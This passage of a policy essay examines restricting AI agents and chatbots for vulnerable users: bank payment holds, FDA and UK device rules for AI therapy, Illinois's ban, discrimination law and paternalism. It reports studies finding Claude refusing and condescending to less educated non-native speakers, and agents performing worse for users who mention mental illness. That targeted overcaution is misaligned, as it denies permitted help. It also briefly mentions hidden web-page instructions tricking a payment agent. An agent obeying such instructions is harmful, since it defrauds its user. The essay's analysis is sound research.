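| Release | Makes the payment if its suspicions are resolved | Makes the payment when the hold ends, unless a regulator or court extends it |
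| Record | Monitors outcomes and reports complaints involving vulnerability | Keeps records of the request, the reasons for the hold, who approved it, the notices and the review |

Both firms can see a large transfer to a new recipient that nearly empties the account. But the agent may remove other signs of fraud. A man following a fraudster's instructions by phone might hesitate or make mistakes on the bank's website, but his agent would make the transfer quickly and correctly. His conversation with the agent may contain the best evidence, such as a mention that the caller told him to keep the transfer secret. The agent's provider could warn him, but the Consumer Duty doesn't require it to if the FCA doesn't regulate the provider.

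The US firm can use Rule 2165 without knowing about his memory problems, because he qualifies by age. If he were 59, the firm would have to reasonably believe that he had a serious enough impairment. The UK bank can delay a suspicious payment by a customer of any age.

The UK bank also has a strong financial reason to pause. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have generally had to reimburse people tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected his ability to protect himself from the scam. US law has no general equivalent.

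A hold on one payment may not stop an agent, which might try smaller payments or a different account if it treats the hold as an obstacle. The firm should therefore also stop similar transfers, and the agent's provider should train it to stop and tell the user when a payment is held for suspected fraud.

Contacting him is harder if the agent manages his email. Both firms can send notices electronically, but the agent might archive or answer a message before he sees it. A call to a number the firm already has would be safer. The firm could also suggest that he hang up and ring the number on his bank card, because the fraudster has already called him pretending to be the bank.

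If he has named his daughter as his trusted contact, the US firm has to notify her as well, unless it can't reach her or suspects her of involvement. UK banks have no general duty to ask customers for a trusted contact, but a UK bank could speak to her if he agreed or if she had a power of attorney over his finances.

If the bank learns from the call that the payment is genuine, for example because he is helping his granddaughter buy a flat, it should release the money quickly and cover any charges or interest caused by the delay. If he still believes the fraudster, four business days may not be long enough to change his mind. The bank may be able to refuse the payment under its terms, but it can't keep extending the delay.

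When a bank holds a payment because of a concern about an agent's instruction, the agent's approval shouldn't be enough to release the money, since the agent would only be repeating that instruction. Mills points out that UK payment rules assume a person gives the approval. The rules don't explain how a bank should treat an agent that was authorised in advance.

Afterwards, the bank could offer to call him before any large payment to a new recipient. It could record that preference without recording a diagnosis. The agent's provider also needs to keep a record of his instructions and the agent's actions, because otherwise the bank may be unable to tell whether he asked for the transfer.

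Whether a defrauded customer gets his money back could depend on whether the fraudster deceived him or his AI agent. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in a web page that trick the agent into making a payment. The UK reimbursement scheme covers customers who are deceived into authorising a payment, so this customer might have to argue that he never authorised it and claim a refund under different rules. US law protects bank customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not against transfers by a person they gave access to the account. The rule doesn't specify whether an AI agent counts as a person.

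## What must health providers and health AI companies do?

Limiting a product to certain patients is routine in medicine. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, the device's label states who should and shouldn't use it. A few mental health apps have such labels, but general chatbots such as ChatGPT don't.

### How a label restricts a treatment

A device's indications for use describe the patients it is for, and its contraindications describe people who shouldn't use it because the risk clearly outweighs any likely benefit. The Flow FL-100, for example, treats depression by passing a weak current through the scalp. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, it is for patients aged 18 and over whose depression hasn't proved resistant to medication, and nobody should use it on broken skin.

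Software can have a label too. Rejoyn is a prescription app for adults 22 and over who have major depression, take antidepressants and are under a clinician's care, according to its FDA label. American device rules count patients as children until they turn 22.

A 19-year-old is outside Rejoyn's indications because the FDA hasn't cleared the app for people of that age. This doesn't mean that the app is dangerous at 19. A doctor can still prescribe it if she thinks it would help, because the label limits only what the company may claim. A contraindication is a much stronger warning than a missing indication.

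Labels can also cover people whom other products exclude. According to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), the FDA cleared Motivista, an app for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, on July 30, 2026. Like Rejoyn, it doesn't use generative AI.

This system relies on a clinician who knows the patient. A psychiatrist deciding whether to prescribe an app can check the patient's records for past episodes of mania. A consumer AI company usually has no records to check, so it has to ask users or guess from their conversations.

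### Why ChatGPT has no label

Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. For mental health, that means diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing a psychiatric condition, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The FDA judges intent largely by the company's claims. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, so ChatGPT has no indications or contraindications, even if many depressed people confide in it.

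The FDA also does little to regulate low-risk "general wellness" products. Moen explains that under guidance revised in January 2026, an app can claim to help with stress, but it loses this exemption if it claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. Two apps could therefore give the same advice about panic attacks, but only the one that claims to help treat the disorder would need the FDA's permission.

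Speakers disagreed about this line at the FDA advisers' meeting on November 6, 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that well-designed wellness products can remain low risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues gives her view some support, since about 1% of the conversations that clinicians reviewed contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

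### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical AI therapy for depression, and then about making it available to more people with less supervision. The committee became more cautious at each step.

| Proposed use | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| Adults with major depression, on prescription | Could improve access, but testing should begin with clinician oversight |
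| Adults with a diagnosis, without a prescription | Worth considering only for mild depression, with reliable proof of the diagnosis |
| Adults without a diagnosis, whom the AI would diagnose and treat | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidality |
| The same, for several conditions | The highest risk of all |
| Anyone aged 21 or under | Prescription only, with continuous clinician oversight and large trials in young people |

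The second row shows how hard it would be to apply a medical restriction to a consumer product. To sell an AI therapy only to people with mild, diagnosed depression, a company would have to verify the diagnosis, judge its severity and stop anyone else from using the account. The committee considered identity controls essential.

Members also worried that people with little access to care would get a chatbot while others got a human. But Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who helped develop an AI therapist called Therabot, opposed rigid rules that limit a product to one diagnosis or require a prescription, partly because many patients have several conditions at once.

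### What the FDA has done since

The committee only advises the FDA, which has not yet turned its recommendations into rules. By September 2026 the agency had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, and none used generative AI to treat a mental health condition, according to Moen.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA's proposal would rate a product's risk on two scales. The first is how independently the AI acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

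FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The FDA has let some unauthorised products reach patients through a pilot called TEMPO, in which it chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while companies collect data from real use. The products must be for use alongside clinician-supervised care, and the FDA considers whether they could pose a serious risk to patients, according to FDA (2026) slides. Two of the first four companies offer mental health products.

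One of them, Limbic, provides an AI voice agent called Unpacked to people with depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 20-minute phone calls, the agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

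Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026). The other product, an app from SonderMind, excludes people experiencing suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, MedTech Dive reports. The app is for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

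These restrictions are targeted, much like a drug's, and have a commercial advantage as well as a clinical one. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA clearance, estimates that Unpacked's exclusions keep the consequences of an error "limited" on the FDA's proposed scale, and that the rating might rise to "moderate" without them. If the FDA adopted the scale, a company could lower its rating, and perhaps the amount of evidence it needs, by excluding more people.

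The pilot also can't show whether the excluded groups would have been safe, because it will collect no data on them. That gap is serious for people with suicidal thoughts, which are a symptom of the depression that Unpacked treats.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency hasn't yet evaluated whether the products in the pilot work. Innolitics therefore goes too far when it also concludes that the FDA found Limbic's evidence sufficient to put the product on the market.

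Excluding people at enrolment isn't enough, because someone may become suicidal in the fifth week of treatment. Unpacked checks each message for risk and passes the patient to a human if it finds any. In Limbic's tests, the detector had an F1 score of 0.69, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. If its recall and precision were equal, it would miss about three in ten risky messages, so the clinicians' own reviews matter a great deal.

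### How the UK classifies the same kind of product

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, also starts from what the maker intends the software for, and then considers how much the software does, under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology. A general chatbot with no medical purpose therefore falls outside the UK device rules too.

If software qualifies as a medical device, its class determines who checks it. Makers can usually declare for themselves that a Class I device meets the rules, but an independent body must assess a Class IIa device. *AI Mental Health Chatbot Predicts Disorders with 93% Accuracy* (Sohail, 2023) reports that Limbic Access, a tool that helps to assess patients, achieved Class IIa status in January 2023. Limbic's listing on a UK government marketplace gives Class I for Limbic Care, its conversational assistant for patients waiting for or receiving therapy.

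So at the time of that listing, the tool that talked to patients during treatment needed less outside scrutiny than the one that assessed them beforehand. A patient who saw that Limbic had a Class IIa product could easily assume the certificate covered both.

### What trials of AI therapists have tested

The Therabot trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, was the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that the researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list.

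Therabot users improved more in all three groups. Among people with depression, users' scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points on a 27-point scale after eight weeks, compared with 4.2 points for those on the waiting list. People without the chatbot therefore improved more than half as much as those who had it, but the 3.7-point difference is large for a treatment available at any hour.

A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are getting nothing may feel worse or rate themselves more harshly. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also can't show whether it works better than a self-help book or a weekly call from a nurse. But knowing that it works better than waiting is still useful for someone who would otherwise get no treatment.

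The trial also involved human supervision. Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that his team monitored all messages in near real time and intervened when necessary. The results therefore can't establish that Therabot would be safe for a million people without that supervision.

The trial had no group for people with psychosis or bipolar disorder, the users towards whom chatbots behaved worst in the simulated audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues. Providers deciding whether to restrict chatbots for these users therefore have almost no clinical evidence either way.

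A newer trial by Limbic's researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, has the same gap. According to Innolitics, it enrolled 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one session with a human CBT therapist, a general AI model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session.

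Limbic's version scored 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the general models, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. About three-quarters of its sessions passed a score that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. But these scores are clinicians' ratings of how good the therapy looked, and they don't measure whether anyone got better. A single session is also weak evidence of what happens when somebody relies on an AI for months.

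Eating disorders show that an exclusion can rest on little evidence. Therabot helped people at high risk of an eating disorder, while Unpacked excludes people who have one. These positions are compatible because the products and the patients differ. Limbic may have no evidence of its own for this group, which is a good reason for caution but is not evidence of harm.

The FDA's advisers wanted future trials to exclude as few people as possible, compare the AI with something better than a waiting list, and report how often it misses a safety problem. But a company can't responsibly begin with unsupervised use by people at high risk of suicide. It could start with close supervision and admit people with more complex illnesses in later trials, as Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested to the advisers.

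### Banning AI therapy for everyone

Illinois chose a universal restriction. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, with the client's written consent if it involves recording a session. They may not let AI:

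- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

Other states have gone less far. Nevada passed a law in 2025 that bars companies from offering AI specifically programmed to provide professional mental health care or claiming that their AI can provide it. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. More states are introducing measures against autonomous AI therapy, according to Fierce Healthcare.

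The best argument for a ban is that it doesn't depend on finding the people at risk. A contraindication for psychosis is useless if the user doesn't mention his psychosis or doesn't realise he has it. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning. A ban also keeps people from spending months with a chatbot instead of getting a treatment that works, a concern the American Psychiatric Association raised with the FDA's advisers. Mario Treto, whose department enforces the Illinois law, argued that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", as quoted in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

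Another stated aim of the Illinois act was to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). That may be a legitimate aim, but it isn't a reason to think patients are safer.

The main argument against a ban is that many people can't get a therapist. A patient who can see a qualified therapist next week loses little if supervised AI is banned, but the Therabot results suggest that a patient facing a six-month wait loses something valuable.

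The Illinois law also seems to restrict the more careful products most. Its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical and professional settings, so ChatGPT probably falls outside the definition as long as OpenAI doesn't offer it as therapy. A woman in Chicago can discuss her panic attacks with ChatGPT, but her therapist apparently can't offer her an AI session that he supervises. The ban on detecting mental states might also stop him from using software that warns him when a client's messages suggest suicidal thoughts.

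Lawmakers could address the strongest objections to AI therapy with a law narrower than a full ban. Few people would defend a chatbot that falsely claims to be a licensed therapist, and banning such claims would take nothing useful from anyone. For supervised products, requiring evidence for each group of patients would prevent much of the harm that a full ban would prevent, while letting patients who benefit keep using them.

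### The duty not to discriminate

A clinic that restricts an AI tool to certain patients must also consider discrimination law. Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include any software that a provider uses to support clinical decisions.

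Since May 1, 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use factors such as age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool that does. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule to the extent that it covered gender identity, but left these duties in place for age and disability.

Suppose a clinic's intake software offers patients with mild depression an AI session this week but puts everyone with a psychotic disorder on a five-month waiting list for a human therapist. The clinic may have a sound clinical reason to keep these patients away from the AI, but it would have trouble defending making its most ill patients wait longest because of their disability. It could reduce the risk by reserving earlier therapist appointments for patients the AI product excludes.

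Section 1557 doesn't ban software from considering age or diagnosis, which good medicine often requires. It also doesn't apply to a company merely because people discuss their health with its chatbot. Limbic, unlike OpenAI's consumer business, is probably covered because it set up its own medical group to treat Medicare patients.

### Agreeing limits while well

People with a history of psychosis are hard to protect with any of these tools. A label can exclude them from a medical product, but not from ChatGPT. *Delusions by Design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they help set the limits instead. A patient and a clinician would write instructions for the AI while the patient is well, covering earlier episodes, the early signs of a relapse and what the AI should do if it detects them. The proposal includes a digital advance statement, which records the patient's wishes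 for a time when illness affects their judgement.

For example, a man whose last episode began with the belief that his neighbours were spying on him might agree to limits that apply if he raises the subject again. His agent won't search for information about the neighbours, and it will hold any email to the police or his employer until the next morning. It will also suggest that he ring his sister, and will message her itself if he has been awake for two nights. He can still use the agent for everything else, and the company doesn't need to apply the same limits to everyone with his diagnosis.

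Psychiatry offers some indirect support. *Crisis-planning interventions for people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder* (Molyneaux et al., 2019) pooled randomised trials of plans patients had made in advance and found about 25% fewer compulsory hospital admissions. Those plans guided human clinicians, so the result doesn't show that an AI would follow such a plan or that following it would prevent a relapse.

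A clinic could enforce an advance statement in a product like Unpacked, because the clinic's staff supervise the sessions and control the account. Nobody has that role in a consumer product, where the clinician can't see the patient's conversations and may discharge him within months. Many US states have laws on psychiatric advance directives, but these concern treatment by health professionals and weren't written for software companies.

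The AI company would therefore have to enforce the limits itself, through a self-exclusion that the man couldn't undo during an episode. The delay and the notice to a relative used in the dementia example would suit him too, and software outside the model should hold the emails. Whether a person should be allowed to bind himself this way is partly an ethical question, but the company would at least be following his own decision.

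No general law requires companies to offer such a feature. If a company advertised it and then ignored users' limits, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could treat the promise as deceptive. The man could also open a second account or switch to another chatbot, and his agreement with the first company would not apply there.

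## Is it unfair or paternalistic to the people it singles out?

A targeted restriction may be unfair to the people it singles out, because it treats them worse than other users by mistake or for a bad reason. It may also be paternalistic, because it overrides a decision that was theirs to make. A detection system that never made mistakes would remove much of the unfairness but none of the paternalism. For example, a woman correctly identified as likely to overspend could still object that the money was hers to spend.

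### Judging people by their group

Suppose scammers cheat 2% of people under 75 who let an agent pay their bills, and 4% of those aged 75 and over. A provider responds by removing the payment tool from everyone in the older group. That group faces twice the risk, but 96% of the people who lose the tool would not have been cheated. One of them is a 78-year-old retired accountant who checks every invoice. She can't leave the group, and nobody has looked at how she handles money.

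John Stuart Mill made the same complaint in *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of individual freedom. He argued that when society overrules people about their own affairs, it relies on general presumptions that outsiders often misapply to individual cases.

The best reply is that individual assessment also relies on generalisations. A bank that studies the accountant's payments judges her by how people with similar payments have behaved, which only puts her in a smaller group. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended the use of generalisations on these grounds in 2003. A provider should still prefer more precise evidence when it is easy to get, but it usually requires more monitoring. To learn that the accountant is careful, the provider would have to examine her bills. She might prefer a crude rule she could quickly get out of to an accurate one that required software to read her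 email.

A compromise is to let group membership prompt extra care without settling the outcome alone, as Xu and colleagues do with a child's age. The agent might check new payees more carefully because of the accountant's age, but it would hold a payment only if the invoice looked wrong.

### Identical treatment can be unequal too

Defenders of targeting can also reply that treating everyone identically isn't fair either. Kempermann and colleagues had an AI model rate answers about health and money, and the same answers scored about two points lower for highly vulnerable users than for a generic user. If a provider gives everyone the same agent, more of the harm falls on the people least able to bear it.

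Models already work less well for some groups than for others, which researchers call a quality-of-service harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this largely to training data, which over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

The best-known test is now mainly of historical interest because it used models released in 2023 and 2024. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, then gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The differences were smaller on the science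 questions, and for GPT-4 they weren't statistically significant.

Claude refused to answer nearly 11% of the time for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no user biography. The other two models didn't refuse these users more often than usual. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. In one reply, Claude said the question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. Claude could answer such questions for other users, so the effect was much like an unannounced, targeted restriction. The researchers acknowledge that many of the biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

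Newer tests have had more mixed results. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) examined whether the difference comes from what users say about themselves or from how they write. They collected more than 24,000 one-sentence responses from two small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the request was in African American or Singaporean dialect and didn't mention identity, refusals fell almost to zero, but the responses were more negative about sensitive subjects such as politics and religion. They constructed the dialect prompts themselves, so real speakers might get different results.

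Fluency also has a modest effect on the quality of a model's answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 writing requests that an AI model had translated from Chinese into more or less fluent English. Improving a feature such as spelling or vocabulary by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Using a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. Some of the gap is hard to avoid, because a request with poorly developed content gives the model less to work with.

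*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports the most relevant test for agents. Agents carried out harmless tasks for a user who gave no biography, an ordinary biography (a project coordinator who likes reading and films), or that biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table shows average task scores for three of the models.

| Model | No biography | Ordinary biography | Biography with mental health condition |
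|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

Adding any biography at all accounted for most of each drop. The sentence about mental health lowered scores by another 3 to 6 points. Another model, GPT-5 mini, scored about 75% in every condition. Yildirim describes the effects of disclosure as modest, and not all of them remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

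Even a small effect of this kind matters when providers design restrictions. If a provider tells the model that a user has bipolar disorder in order to protect her, the model may become worse at booking her train tickets. Software outside the model can hold a large payment without giving the model any reason to treat her differently.

### When the mistakes fall on the same people

Errors are easier to accept when they are spread evenly, but face-based age checks misjudge some groups more often than others, as NIST's tests found for sex and region of birth. A young woman whom one service mistakes for a child will probably have the same trouble at the next, especially if both use the same supplier. A company may find a 5% error rate tolerable, but nearly every product she tries could misjudge her age.

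Providers can measure errors separately for each group and correct the worst differences, but they can't make every measure equal. Suppose a detector finds 80% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else in two groups of 1,000 people, one with 100 vulnerable people and the other with 20. About 36% of the people flagged in the first group would not be vulnerable, compared with about 75% in the second.

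- In the first group it flags 80 vulnerable people and 45 others, so 64% of its flags are correct.
- In the second group it flags 16 vulnerable people and 49 others, so only 25% are correct.

The error rates are identical, but a flag in the second group is far more likely to be a mistake. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when base rates differ, no imperfect detector can have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups.

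Equal false positive rates are probably the better goal for a restriction, because they give people in every group who don't need the restriction the same chance of losing a feature by mistake. The reliability of flags matters more when a human reviewer has to decide how seriously to take one.

### Losing a service that is hard to replace

The same restriction can burden one person much more than another. Without his shopping agent, a sighted man has to spend ten minutes on a website, while a blind man may have to ask a neighbour to type in his card number because his screen reader can't handle the checkout page.

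AI also gives some disabled people privacy from human helpers. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Foundation for the Blind survey in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. If a provider withdraws the AI reader, these people may have to show their bank statements to a relative again.

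Similar reasoning applies to emotional support. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots helped isolated users, including students with suicidal thoughts who had nobody else to talk to. Making the chatbot colder could remove that help without providing human contact in its place.

But people with few alternatives often also have the least protection against an agent's mistakes. A mistaken £300 purchase does far more harm to someone with £40 left until payday than to someone with savings. Poverty can therefore strengthen the case for a spending limit as well as the case for keeping the agent. The fairest restriction would remove only the risky function and provide another way to do the same task. For example, the agent could stop making automatic purchases above £100 for the blind man, and staff could complete them with him by phone.

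### Having to prove that you should get it back

People who are wrongly restricted may have to reveal more about themselves than users who were never suspected. Adults without a passport or driving licence may fail an age check. Someone a detector has labelled manic is worse off, because he has to discuss his state of mind with the company that removed his tools.

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell AI assistants. Participants usually mentioned a need rather than a diagnosis. A wheelchair user, for example, might ask for ideas for an accessible date. They saw the assistant as a listener that wouldn't judge them, but also as a company that stores data, and they disliked it when memory features carried facts about their disability into unrelated conversations. The researchers cite an earlier analysis of 80 ChatGPT users, which found that 35% had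 health information in the product's memory and that ChatGPT had created 96% of memory entries without being asked.

A provider could use what people reveal in their requests, such as a disability, to decide who loses a feature. A disabled user who learned this would have good reason to stop asking the agent for accessible restaurants. The agent would then be less useful to her, even if nobody restricted it.

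Providers can often ask users what protection they need instead of which group they belong to. For example, a provider can ask every user, "Would you like payments over £100 to wait until tomorrow?" The delay protects people with bipolar disorder, people with dementia and people who shop after drinking, and nobody has to say which of these applies to them.

Special treatment can be insulting even when it is lenient. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that models refused substantially less often when the speaker was blind, and argues that giving certain groups more latitude casts them as inherently weak. A safer version of an agent would have the same problem if it were presented to users as "for your condition."

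### Overriding a choice or checking it

Mill held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, not merely for his own good. He allowed people to warn, persuade and plead with someone who was about to do something foolish. He would therefore have accepted a scam warning, but not a rule that took the payment tool away for the user's own good.

He was writing about the law and public opinion, and a company that declines to offer a feature isn't compelling anyone in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) uses a broader definition that can include companies. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because whoever is acting believes it will benefit that person. Companies often have other motives, such as avoiding lawsuits, so many of their restrictions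 aren't purely paternalistic, though the user loses the feature either way. The objection is weaker when the user can easily switch to another provider, and stronger when a law imposes the same limit on all providers.

A company is also an odd guardian for its users. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates for who has the standing to define what is good for a person. A shopping agent's provider may earn more when its users buy more, and those users did not choose it to look after their long-term interests.

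The American philosopher Joel Feinberg narrowed Mill's principle in a way that helps with AI agents. Hard paternalism overrides a competent adult's voluntary choice for the adult's own good, and Feinberg rejected it as a basis for criminal law. Soft paternalism allows interference only when the choice isn't voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. In Mill's well-known example, anyone may hold back a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge if there is no time to warn him. Once he understands the danger, a soft paternalist has to let him decide.

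According to Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought a choice could be less than fully voluntary because of:

- coercion;
- a mistake about an important fact;
- an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking;
- faulty reasoning;
- a lack of careful thought.

The more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. The widower who tries to send £38,000 to a fraudster is mistaken about who called him, so holding the payment is soft paternalism. If a man understands his finances and wants to spend £2,000 on a guitar he can't afford, stopping him would be hard paternalism.

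One way to tell whether a restriction checks a user's choice is to ask whether anything he could say would end it. A hold on a payment ends when he shows that he understands the payment and still wants to make it. If a provider permanently removes a tool from everyone with his diagnosis, nothing he says will restore it, so the provider isn't checking his choice.

Agents complicate this because the choice may not have started with the user. *Who's in Charge?* found AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and some users seemed to follow them word for word. When an agent proposes a purchase and its user taps "approve", a second check interferes more with the agent's idea than with the user's. Xu and colleagues add that a person under a partner's control may consent firmly, so a confident answer isn't always evidence of a free choice.

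Arneson himself defends hard paternalism in some cases. He argues that the right to run one's own life can be infringed slightly, as by a seat belt law, or severely, as by a theocracy. When a slight interference would spare the person enormous harm, he considers it fanatical to insist on the right. This argument could justify making every user wait ten minutes before an agent empties a savings account. It gives much less support to a lifelong ban on using the agent for payments. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, similarly allows that people who usually prefer gentle measures might accept mandates when the evidence is very strong.

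### Would removing the purchasing function pass a milder test?

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a standard that both supporters and opponents of regulation might accept. A measure is "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly helps people who make errors while doing little or no harm to people who don't. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, explains the problem it was meant to solve. A rule that forces every car buyer to pay for airbags necessarily harms some buyers who would have been better off without them. A measure that people can decline avoids much of that harm.

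Removing an agent's purchasing function helps some people who overspend, because buying many things by hand takes longer than asking an agent to do it. But someone determined to shop will still use the websites, and people who spend sensibly lose one of the main reasons to have an agent. Restricting only a flagged group reduces the number of people who lose this function, but careful shoppers in the group still lose it.

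| Version | Help for people who overspend | Cost to people who don't | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the function from everyone | Some | High | No |
| Remove it from a flagged group, with no way to restore it | Some, if the system detects them | High for those in the group or flagged by mistake | No |
| Leave it off until the user turns it on, with a day's delay | Some, mainly for people acting on impulse | A single day's wait | Probably |
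| Hold unusually large purchases for 24 hours | Considerable, if they reconsider | Small, unless the purchase is urgent | Probably |

American law already uses delay this way by giving buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. Providers could also check whether a measure really is such a small burden on careful users. If nine in ten users restored the purchasing function as soon as they could, the default would be mostly a nuisance.

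Critics worry that such measures will become stricter over time. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the academic proposals behind this approach as ranging from mild to "downright intrusive". A 24-hour hold could become a week, for example, and a £500 threshold could fall to £50. A provider could reduce that risk by publishing the limits and letting users change them.

### The disability rights case

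Mill made an exception for children, whom he thought others must protect from their own actions. He extended it to societies he considered immature, and defended despotism as a legitimate way to improve them. Disabled adults have reason to be wary of this kind of argument, because families and institutions have long compared them to children to justify controlling their lives.

The American disability advocate Robert Perske popularised the phrase "dignity of risk" in 1972. He argued that people with intellectual disabilities need the ordinary risks that everyone else learns and grows from, and that too much safety can be degrading. Suppose a 32-year-old man with Down's syndrome wants his agent to order an £80 football shirt, which would leave him short of money until Friday. Most men his age have made worse spending decisions. If the agent refuses because of his disability, he loses the shirt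 and the chance to learn what being short of money is like.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, reflects similar principles. It presumes that a person has capacity, and an unwise decision, a diagnosis, or the person's age or appearance isn't enough to show otherwise. Capacity depends on the decision and when the person has to make it. The test is whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Before anyone concludes that the person can't, they must take all practicable steps to help.

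The Act is about decisions that others make for a person, and wasn't written for product design. As an ethical standard, however, it rules out the easiest targeted restriction, which is switching off a tool because of a diagnosis in the user's records. The agent could instead explain the purchase in simple terms ("If you buy this, you will have £6 until Friday") and check whether he has understood. If he has, it should order the shirt.

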